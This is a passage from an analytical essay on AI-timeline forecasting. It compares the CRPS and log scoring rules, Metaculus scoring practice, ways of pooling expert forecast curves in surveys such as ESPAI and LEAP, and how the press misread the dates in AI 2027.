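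The log score is calculated from a probability density, so each peak needs a width. If each peak is one year wide, the honest forecast has a density of 0.5 per year in both 2028 and 2060, and an even spread over the 33 calendar years has a density of 1/33 per year. Their log scores are 0.7 and 3.5, a difference of 2.8, because the honest forecast's density at the actual date is 16.5 times as high. If each peak is a month wide, the ratio rises to 198 and the difference to 5.3, while the difference in CRPS stays near 2.5 years.

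The two scores disagree even more about a surprise. The table adds the case in which AGI arrives in 2044, with log scores worked out by calendar year:

| Forecast | CRPS if 2028 or 2060 | CRPS if 2044 | Log score if 2028 or 2060 | Log score if 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 2028, half on 2060 | 8 | 8 | 0.7 | infinite |
| Even spread over 2028–2060 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Certain of 2044 | 16 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

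Under CRPS, the two-peaked forecaster does no worse if AGI arrives between the peaks, in a year they had ruled out, than if it arrives in a year they had named. This looks wrong to many people. It happens because CRPS adds up a score for every deadline, and the forecaster gave 50% for each deadline in the gap, which scores the same whether or not AGI has arrived by then. The log score gives the worst possible result if AGI arrives in 2044, but it does the same for near misses. A forecaster who put 50% on 2029 and 50% on 2061 would get an infinite log score if AGI arrived in 2028, and a CRPS of 9.

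The right score depends on the purpose. According to the scoringrules documentation, the ranking of forecasters generally depends on the scoring rule. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* simulated biased expert estimates and found that other statistical measures detected important biases that CRPS did not. The log score is better for checking whether forecasters foresaw a gap, provided there are enough questions to average out its occasional enormous penalties.

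CRPS also grows without limit if a forecaster gives AGI some chance of never arriving and it arrives. If that chance was 20%, every deadline after the arrival adds at least 0.2² = 0.04 to the score, so scorers have to stop counting at some final date. The log score can treat "not by 2100" as one more possible outcome.

### What Metaculus uses

Metaculus grades its forecasters with log scores. When it revised its system in late 2023, it weighed scores like CRPS against scores like the log score, which use only the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. In a survey, many users found CRPS-like scores unintuitive for two-peaked forecasts, and many disliked that the log score gives no credit for being close. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score. It also wants to reward accuracy about unlikely but consequential events, and the log score distinguishes more sharply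 between, say, 1% and 0.1%.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a uniform layer with a height of 0.01 to every curve to prevent infinite penalties. The site then reports a Baseline score, in which higher is better and a flat curve gets 0. On a continuous question, this score can range from −230 to +183. On the scale these limits imply, a forecast with two one-year peaks, on a question covering exactly 2028 to 2060, would earn about +140 if AGI arrived during either peak and −230 if it arrived between them. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question.

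People can revise their forecasts, so Metaculus averages each person's score from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Without this rule, forecasters could game a question such as whether a new astronaut will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so they could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later.

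Forecasts therefore earn few points when an AI milestone arrives early. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) opened in October 2024 and will close in January 2070. If it resolves in October 2028, only four of those 45 years will count, and everyone's score will shrink by more than 90%.

Most of the curve would also go ungraded if that question resolved before 2030, where its range begins. Metaculus grades an outcome outside the range as if the question were yes-or-no. In one snapshot, the 17 forecasters on the question had a median of December 2035 and gave 26.5% to dates before 2030. Only that 26.5% would affect the score, so a forecaster with peaks in the 2030s and 2060s would score the same as one with a smooth curve if both gave the same probability to dates before 2030.

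An older Metaculus analysis of its own record on AI covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones. It compares two ways of combining forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result toward the extremes to correct for excessive caution.

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, continuous questions |
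|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

(The analysis rescales each continuous question to run from 0 to 1, so its CRPS is an average Brier score over all thresholds in the range.)

The Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction both beat an uninformed forecast. The Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but worse on continuous ones, where its log score was also worse, at 0.842 against 0.969. On that page, higher is better for the log score and lower is better for CRPS, and a commenter at first thought the two scores gave opposite rankings. Metaculus explains that the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the continuous AI questions that went worst, and that pushing it further toward the extremes increased the overconfidence. CRPS,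 which cannot exceed 1 on this scale, penalizes such errors only mildly.

A Brier score of 0.207 can reflect good forecasting, even though it is close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 40% forecasts come true 40% of the time, would expect a worse score than 0.207 on any question with a probability between about 30% and 70%. Scores are therefore useful for comparing people on the same questions, but a score on its own is a poor measure of skill. Luck also matters with only 64 questions. In simulations that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

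### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

More recent evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Epoch AI compared their answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
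|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

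The medians were good on most benchmarks and poor on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so its interval figure may reflect the older number.)

Pooling all 906 intervals gives a hit rate of about 77%, close to the intended 80% and much better than psychologists' findings on overconfidence would suggest. But giving an interval was optional, and well under half of the respondents to each question gave one. The intervals also concern only seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as revenue, changes the hit rate considerably.

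Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts from a wider range of people and finds most of them too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast a rate of only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

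Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome is inside the stated interval or on course to be. The other two missed by predicting much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have three or fewer of five outcomes fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

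Todd's explanation is more informative than the count. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster one. As in Murray's growth example, neither view of the future supported the compromise figure. A forecast that put some probability around each trend would have scored better than a narrow one centered between them, and much better under the log score. Todd made this diagnosis in hindsight and also reports underrating the chance of further acceleration, so the compromise explains only part of the error.

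### Late answers and single outcomes

All these questions had deadlines within a year or two. The dates people most want to know may take decades to resolve, and good short-term scores are only weak evidence that someone can forecast them well. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the AI research benchmarks as those who expected it later, and Epoch AI found that the small difference could easily be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 on the leaderboard, with the worst result on RE-Bench, where Kokotajlo expected too much progress. The high rank is little evidence of whether Kokotajlo's dates for AGI are better than those of someone who expects it in the 2040s.

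Scorers can grade part of a long-range forecast early, because a version of CRPS that counts only the deadlines that have already passed is still proper. By January 2030, it could grade what people had said about 2028 and 2029. If AGI had not arrived, the forecaster who split their probability between 2028 and 2060 would have a worse score than someone who had spread theirs evenly, and would stay behind for many years even if AGI then arrived in 2060. Two people who agreed about the 2020s but disagreed about everything later would have identical scores at that point.

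Even an early answer can take years to become official. On LEAP's question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, the median expert in *Wave 2* (2025) gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. A tenth of the experts gave 95% or more for 2040. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came on 8 September 2026, more than thirteen years before the 2040 deadline.

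The question resolves by the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The superforecaster Dan Mayland went through these rules in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs LEAP. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A solution from September 2026 cannot meet these conditions by the end of 2027. Experts who gave 10% for 2027 should get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while anyone who foresaw the breakthrough and answered 90% should get 0.81. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and answered 2%. For the only Millennium problem solved earlier, the award came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve "no"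 as well.

Todd estimated a 7% chance by December 2027, which Todd now calls "woefully off". That is true of it as a forecast of what AI would achieve, but it would earn almost full marks under LEAP's rules. Forecasts are scored on the question as written, so someone who paid attention to the exact wording can score well despite misjudging the technology.

If the 2040 question resolves "yes", the Brier scores will be 0.16 for the median forecast of 60%, 0.49 for the lower quartile of 30%, 0.04 for the upper quartile of 81%, and 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The outcome will be strong evidence for a 95% forecast over a 10% forecast, since it is 9.5 times as likely under the higher one. It will barely distinguish 60% from 81%, where the ratio is only 1.35, and it cannot show that 60% was too low, because events with a 60% chance happen more often than not.

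A tournament can have too few questions to tell good forecasters apart. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, but results varied so much between questions that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so these scores can detect larger differences.

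The problem is worse for a two-peaked forecast of a single event. If AGI arrives in 2028, a forecaster who was torn between 2028 and 2060 will score worse under any proper rule than a rival who was certain of 2028. The log score will favor the rival by a factor of two, because the rival put twice the probability on the right year. But the scores would be the same whether the rival had better evidence or was overconfident and lucky, and the outcome will never test the 2060 peak separately. Only a record of many similar forecasts could show whether events to which this forecaster gives even odds happen about half the time.

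## What happens when many forecasters are combined into one curve?

Most published AI forecasts come from groups. A survey team collects hundreds of individual curves and combines them into one for publication. The method of combining them determines whether disagreement between people appears as two peaks, as a wide spread or not at all.

Suppose that n forecasters each have a cumulative curve Fᵢ(x), the chance that AGI has arrived by date x, and a quantile function Qᵢ(p), the date by which that chance reaches p. The survey team can fix a date and combine the probabilities, or fix a probability and combine the dates. With equal weights, the main methods are:

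- linear pool: F(x) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(x)
- quantile averaging: Q(p) = (1/n) Σ Qᵢ(p)
- median of curves: F(x) = the median of F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x)
- geometric mean of odds: F(x)/(1 − F(x)) = [Π Fᵢ(x)/(1 − Fᵢ(x))]^(1/n)

The linear pool is a mixture over forecasters instead of possible worlds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 90% probability means odds of 9.

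The median usually gives the same curve whether the team takes it over probabilities or over dates. A majority of forecasters give at least a 30% chance of advanced AI by 2040 exactly when a majority put the date at which they reach 30% at 2040 or earlier. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two versions are equivalent under certain conditions. They may differ when the number of forecasters is even, because there may be no single middle forecaster.

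### Two experts thirty years apart

One expert's forecast might be a normal curve centered on 2030 and another's a normal curve centered on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 2 years.

The linear pool gives each expert's curve half the weight, so it has equal peaks at 2030 and 2060 and almost nothing between them. Quantile averaging instead averages the experts' dates at each probability level. Their 10% dates, 2027 and 2057, average to 2042, their medians average to 2045, and their 90% dates average to 2047 or 2048. The result is a normal curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of 2 years. Each expert sees less than a one-in-a-billion chance that AGI will arrive within that curve's 80% interval.

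The geometric mean of odds even produces a combined forecast that is more confident than either expert, about a date that both of them rule out. The experts' odds of advanced AI by 2045 are exact opposites, so the combined chance is 50%. A year later, one expert's odds are 40 times as high and the other's are 51 times as high, so the combined odds are about 45 times as high, which is a 98% chance.

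| Method | Width of the 80% interval | Chance of a date between 2040 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert alone | 5 years | less than 1 in a million |
| Linear pool | 33 years | less than 1 in a million |
| Quantile averaging | 5 years | 99% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14 months | almost 100% |

With only two experts, the median of their curves is ambiguous. Taking the midpoint of their probabilities gives the linear pool, while taking the midpoint of their dates gives quantile averaging. A third expert removes the ambiguity. If the third curve has the same width and is centered on 2031, the median curve is identical to it and no longer reflects the 2060 view.

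Every method in the table that combines the experts' forecasts gives a median of 2045. This includes the linear pool, whose cumulative curve is almost flat at 50% from about 2036 to 2054. A survey team that pools the probabilities but publishes only the median therefore reports a date that neither expert believes, even though its pooled data still contain both peaks.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show for the general case that the linear pool and the quantile average also have the same mean, and that the quantile average has the lower variance. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all values of p, so averaging the quantiles averages the means. The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their means, here 4 + 225 = 229, for a standard deviation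 of about 15 years. The quantile average's variance does not include the 225, so the experts' disagreement adds no width.

Quantile averaging keeps two peaks if every forecaster has the same two peaks. When two people both split their belief evenly between 2030 and 2060, all the methods return that same split. But if one person gives 2030 a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, with the rest on 2060, the first person's date is about 2030 between the 40% and 60% quantiles, while the second's is about 2060. Quantile averaging therefore puts 20% of the probability around 2045. The linear pool gives 2030 and 2060 a 50% chance each.

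### Why averaging dates can forecast better

Quantile averaging looks absurd in this example, but sensible after a small change in what the experts know. Suppose the date of AGI is 2040 plus a hardware shift and a software shift. The shifts are independent, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 years. One expert knows the hardware shift and the other knows the software shift. Each correctly reports a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4 years, centered on 2040 plus the shift they know.

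The midpoint between their dates is now a better guess than either date because it uses both pieces of information. Its typical error is 2.8 years, so the quantile average, with a standard deviation of 4 years, is too wide. The linear pool is even wider, at about 4.9 years, because it counts the difference between the experts as further uncertainty.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, when experts are both well calibrated and independent, the median of their curves is narrower and better calibrated than the linear pool.

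The experts whose forecasts center on 2030 and 2060 cannot both be well calibrated. If they were, the gap between their central dates would have a standard deviation of at most 4 years, and the actual gap of 30 years is more than seven times that. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and even if the other is right, the average of their forecasts will usually be wrong.

If one of the two experts turns out to be right, the linear pool has an expected CRPS of 8.1 years and the quantile average 13.9 years, where lower is better. If the date instead falls in the middle, around 2045, with the same 2-year spread, the scores are 6.9 and 1.1 years. Quantile averaging therefore has the better expected score if the date falls there more than about half the time, even though both experts say it won't.

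Economic forecasters may often be in that position. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the quantile average with the linear pool on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reaches a less favorable conclusion from 49 studies of expert judgment. A statistical test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average's stated probabilities as inaccurate in 28 of them. If those probabilities were accurate, chance would produce only two or three rejections. The combined forecasts were the most tightly concentrated of those compared, but often in the wrong place.

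A narrower combination helps when the linear pool is too wide, and hurts when the individual forecasts are already too narrow. For AI dates, the second problem seems more serious. ESPAI respondents' intervals probably leave out much of the uncertainty, and a quantile average is about as narrow as a typical individual forecast. The linear pool adds width wherever people disagree, which partly offsets their overconfidence. The economic evidence comes from people who forecast familiar quantities and get regular feedback, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting the arrival of AGI.

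### Accuracy and description are different aims

Someone who combines forecasts may want the best available prediction or a summary of what the forecasters believe. These aims can lead to very different results, as in the example of the hardware and software experts. The best prediction would add both shifts to 2040, which could give a date outside the range of the two experts' central estimates. That date would not describe either expert's opinion well, even though it would be an excellent forecast.

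Karger and colleagues use one method for their main results and another to study disagreement. For the main results, they take the median of each quantile separately, first for everyone's 10% figures, then the 50% figures, then the 90% figures. They regard each person's answers as noisy estimates and, citing Lichtendahl and colleagues, expect this method to be more accurate. To study disagreement, they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves in a linear pool. They say that they did not design this pool for calibration, and that methods which aim at calibration "collapse disagreement between forecasters".

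For economists' forecasts of annual growth by 2030, the two methods give these 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Median of each quantile | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |

The pooled intervals are only 20–30% wider, because most of the variance in these forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The choice of method matters much more when people disagree about a date by decades.

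When Karger and colleagues pool forecasts that assume a particular scenario, they weight each person in proportion to the probability that person gave the scenario. In the pool for rapid progress, an economist who gave that scenario 25% counts five times as much as one who gave it 5%. Without this weighting, the pools for the separate scenarios would not add up to the overall pool. But the weighting also makes the pooled curve for rapid progress mostly reflect people who consider rapid progress more likely, whereas the medians give those people no extra weight.

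### How ESPAI built its headline curves

ESPAI has used a linear pool in all three published rounds. For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, averaged the respondents' gamma curves, with equal weight for the two forms of the question. The 2022 and 2023 rounds followed the same procedure. The year in which the average curve reaches 50% became the headline:

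| Round | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2016 figure for FAOL comes from the original estimate of 122 years. The 2025 journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper on the later rounds gives 2136.)

Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year on the combined HLMI curve moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% year moved about two years later, from 2025 to 2027. The early part of the curve became steeper, but a reader who saw only the medians would think the whole forecast had moved earlier.

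*Forecasting AI Progress* used an alternative to the linear pool for the similar 2019 survey. It fitted gamma curves in the same way, then drew a single curve using the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. The paper gives several reasons for this choice, including evidence that the method is more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The resulting curve was steeper than the linear pool, though its 50% year, 2060, was almost the same. A gamma curve has at most one peak, so this method cannot show two camps even when respondents are sharply divided.

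The survey was run at least once more, in 2024. In July 2025 its lead author, Katja Grace, wrote that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no results from that round, and its newest post was an October 2025 FAQ about the survey's methods.

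### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made three changes to the 2023 calculation. The first, a switch from gamma curves to more flexible ones, hardly affected the combined result. The second merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, with equal weight for each question. The third replaced the linear pool with the median of curves.

| Combined forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 80% |
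|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Merged, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

This table gives 2110 as the 50% year for FAOL, but the published figure is 2116. Grace and colleagues report 2116 in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version, and Adamczewski's text also quotes it as their result. Adamczewski doesn't explain the difference. It may come from the newly written code, or it may be a mistake, since 2110 is also the 80% year for HLMI. The six-year difference is small compared with a range of almost eight centuries.

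Adamczewski merged the two questions because HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same milestone, and because publishing two dates lets readers choose the one they prefer. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only HLMI and one gave both. The merged median of 2073 corrects this imbalance, but it is a compromise, 26 years after the published HLMI median and 43 years before the FAOL median. If the gap exists because respondents pictured different achievements, 2073 does not represent their forecast for either one.

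The 80% year for FAOL is so late because a linear pool can't reach 80% until the average probability does. Even in 2500, when most respondents' curves are close to 100%, a sizable minority are low enough to hold the average down. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the curves do, however low the rest are.

For the same reason, the median curve looks more confident. Suppose nine forecasters have central dates ten years apart, from 2030 to 2110, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The median curve is then the fifth forecaster's, centered on 2070, with an 80% interval five years wide, while the linear pool's 80% interval runs from 2033 to 2107. The median curve's width reflects how unsure a typical forecaster is, but almost none of the disagreement between forecasters. Merging two sets of answers that differ by decades should have widened the ESPAI forecast, so the narrowing from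 79 or 792 years to 55 must come from using the median.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement and calls the linear pool "a reasonable option". The stated reason for preferring the median is convenience, since it gives the same answer for probabilities as for dates.

The other methods failed on this survey's data. Averaging dates fails because nothing limits how late an answer can be. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, which allowed answers up to the year 5000, the 50% dates had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. ESPAI's means are far later because a huge number stands in for "never".

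The geometric mean of odds has the opposite appeal, because it is sensitive to extreme probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one person forecasts 10% and another forecasts either 1% or 0.1%. Choosing the lower forecast reduces the ordinary average only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, which leaves it undefined. This is a problem because many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

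Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme answers, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that with caps at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds came close to the linear pool. In effect, analysts who use the linear pool ignore how far anyone's answer goes beyond those limits. That seems a lot to ignore in a survey that asked for 10% and 90% dates. But not every extreme answer should be taken literally. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) attributes the answers of the quarter of experts who are apparently certain of full automation by 2103 to overconfidence.

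Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, which keeps the combined curve as it is and adds a shaded band containing the middle half of the individual curves. ESPAI's own charts had a narrow band around the average, but it showed only how precisely the survey had measured that average. In the new chart, the median curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, while a quarter of the experts give less than 1% and another quarter give more than 60%. By 2103 the median is 80%, and the middle half ranges from 25% to 100%.

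## How have published AI dates been misread, and what reporting works better?

Readers can mistake a published figure for a different one, however carefully a research team combines its forecasts. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its main authors, each put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%.

### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in January 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's history of past forecasts, it stayed there until February 2025, when Kokotajlo moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument about how much AI would still lack after mastering the existing benchmarks. Lifland's median was 2031 when the scenario was published in April 2025.

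*AI 2027* kept its original date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, so the title was defensible as the mode of their forecasts.

Murray describes 2027 as the scenario's median. It was Kokotajlo's median when the writing started, but no longer was when the scenario was published. The mistake is easy to make, since Lifland says in the interview that the team tried to show what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that means the median or the mode.

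A detailed story has the same problem with events as with dates. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer who always chooses the most likely development will leave it out, even though it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. A story written this way describes an unusually quiet future, and Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises.

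The scenario does have two endings. In one, the leading company races ahead and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings follow from the same events in 2027, so they convey uncertainty only about the outcome, not the date.

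### How the press measured the delay

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and Inc. magazine ran similar stories.

The AI Futures Project objected that several of these articles implied its members had once been confident about 2027. It also objected that the articles compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure, either Kokotajlo's new median or the date the new model gave with median parameters. Some articles also presented the results for Lifland's parameters, which the model's website displayed by default, as Kokotajlo's view.

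The project called the comparison of old and new dates "wrong" without calculating how large the error was, but its figures are enough for an estimate. The new modal year in the table is the peak of the curve Ord discusses in the essay for Forethought. Where a source gives only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
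| Kokotajlo's mode with Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |
| Lifland's median with Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Old mode with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | about 7½ years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Mixing a mode with a median added about a year to Kokotajlo's delay, and mistaking Lifland's median for Kokotajlo's would have added another four. (The last row is only an illustration, because the website showed the model's output and not Lifland's personal forecast.)

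The AI Futures Project was partly responsible for the confusion over AI 2027. It admitted that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", which left journalists with the year in the scenario's title and a new date in a social media post. The project has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first.

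The delay soon shrank. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its members' medians about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That put Kokotajlo's median near the middle of 2029 and Lifland's near the middle of 2033. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

But the August figures are not fully comparable with the older ones, because the AI Futures Project now assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A journalist who compares December 2030 with the newest forecast could therefore mistake a change in assumptions for a change of mind. The same mistake is possible with the November forecast, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

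### A share of votes reported as a probability

Unlike the confusion over *AI 2027*, which arose between its authors and the press, the confusion in the first LEAP report arose within the research team. The report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

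*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post by titotal, identifies three different questions in the report. The main text presented the answers as probabilities of each kind of progress. A footnote described them as probabilities that panelists would choose each scenario. The questionnaire asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario.

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Together, these estimates give the panel about a 36% chance of choosing "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

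The same arithmetic works backward from the published figure. An expert who expects those percentages of panelists to choose "rapid" in each case, and who reports an average share of 23%, gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If the expert expects just 10% to choose "rapid" by mistake, that chance is about 16%. If the expert misread the question and gave a probability instead, that chance is 23%.

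At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others probably misread it too. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what forecasters were being asked. Nobody knows how many people answered the question as written and how many answered a misreading of it, so no formula can recover the probabilities from the published averages.

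The 28% for slow progress also had to cover any progress slower than the scenario described, because respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. The slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, argued that someone who expected much less than this had no way to say so. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed to explain that a scenario was only the best match among the three.

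After the criticism, the institute changed its sentence to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but few readers would ask how a panel will vote. The institute said it wanted a question it could score, since people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed but anyone can count the panel's votes. It also argued that asking about other panelists' answers helps separate a stubborn person's opinion from the group's.

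titotal accepts the need for scoring but points out that one vote share can come from very different beliefs. An expert might answer 50% because rapid progress is as likely as not, or because the panel will choose at random whatever happens. titotal's solution is to ask directly for the probability of each kind of progress, and then ask a separate question that can be scored, such as which scenario most panelists will choose.

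The Forecasting Research Institute asked a better question about AGI in its eighth LEAP wave, but a heading in its summary still leaves out a condition. The heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date, and only the text below it explains that this date assumes the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Without that condition, the median is around 2057, so someone who reads only the heading gets a date about seven years too early.

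### What Metaculus and ESPAI show

Metaculus shows readers a range as well as a single date. Its 2026 list of questions gives a median of 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, beside an unlabelled range from March 2028 to October 2036, so a newcomer cannot tell that half of the probability lies outside the range. The median is also given to the exact day, although the range is eight and a half years wide. For the time between a weaker form of general AI and superintelligence, the list gives 28.1 months, with a range from 8.45 to 117 months.

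The range of a forecast can also change substantially while the median barely moves. In early 2025 the general AI question had a median of 4 April 2030, and the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Since then the median has moved only seven months later, but the start of that range has moved about 17 months later and the end about 18 months earlier. The range now covers eight and a half years instead of eleven and a half. Some of the movement at the early end was inevitable as time passed without a system that met the criteria. Someone who follows only the median would see a small delay and miss that the forecast has become much narrower.

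The older Metaculus page listed a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199, which the compact list leaves out. The omission hardly matters here, but if a forecaster gave "not this century" a 20% chance, it would hide an important part of their belief.

Other displays leave out the range. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks Metaculus users about the weaker form of general AI. A 2025 copy of the question shows a "current estimate" of 17 October 2027, with no range in the text beside it.

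News reports can easily turn a median date into a prediction. In 2023 The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the Metaculus community "currently predicts" the announcement of weak general AI in January 2026. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and the 2026 list gives a median of September 2027. The 2023 forecast wasn't necessarily bad, because its median left a 50% chance of a later date.

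A writer citing ESPAI also has to choose between two milestones, HLMI and the automation of every occupation. Adamczewski found that six of seven articles gave only the HLMI date, in a count that covered academic work but not newspapers. Ord's essay argues against summarizing timelines with one number, but it too shows ESPAI curves only for HLMI. Those curves make the uncertainty clear, but readers can't tell from them that the same survey's median for automating every occupation is almost seventy years later.

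### Alternatives to the median

A good way to test a reporting format is to apply it to the views of a forecaster who puts half of the probability on 2027–2032, the other half on 2054–2074, and none in between.

| Format | What the forecaster would publish | Does the gap show? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2040, or any other year from 2032 to 2054 | No |
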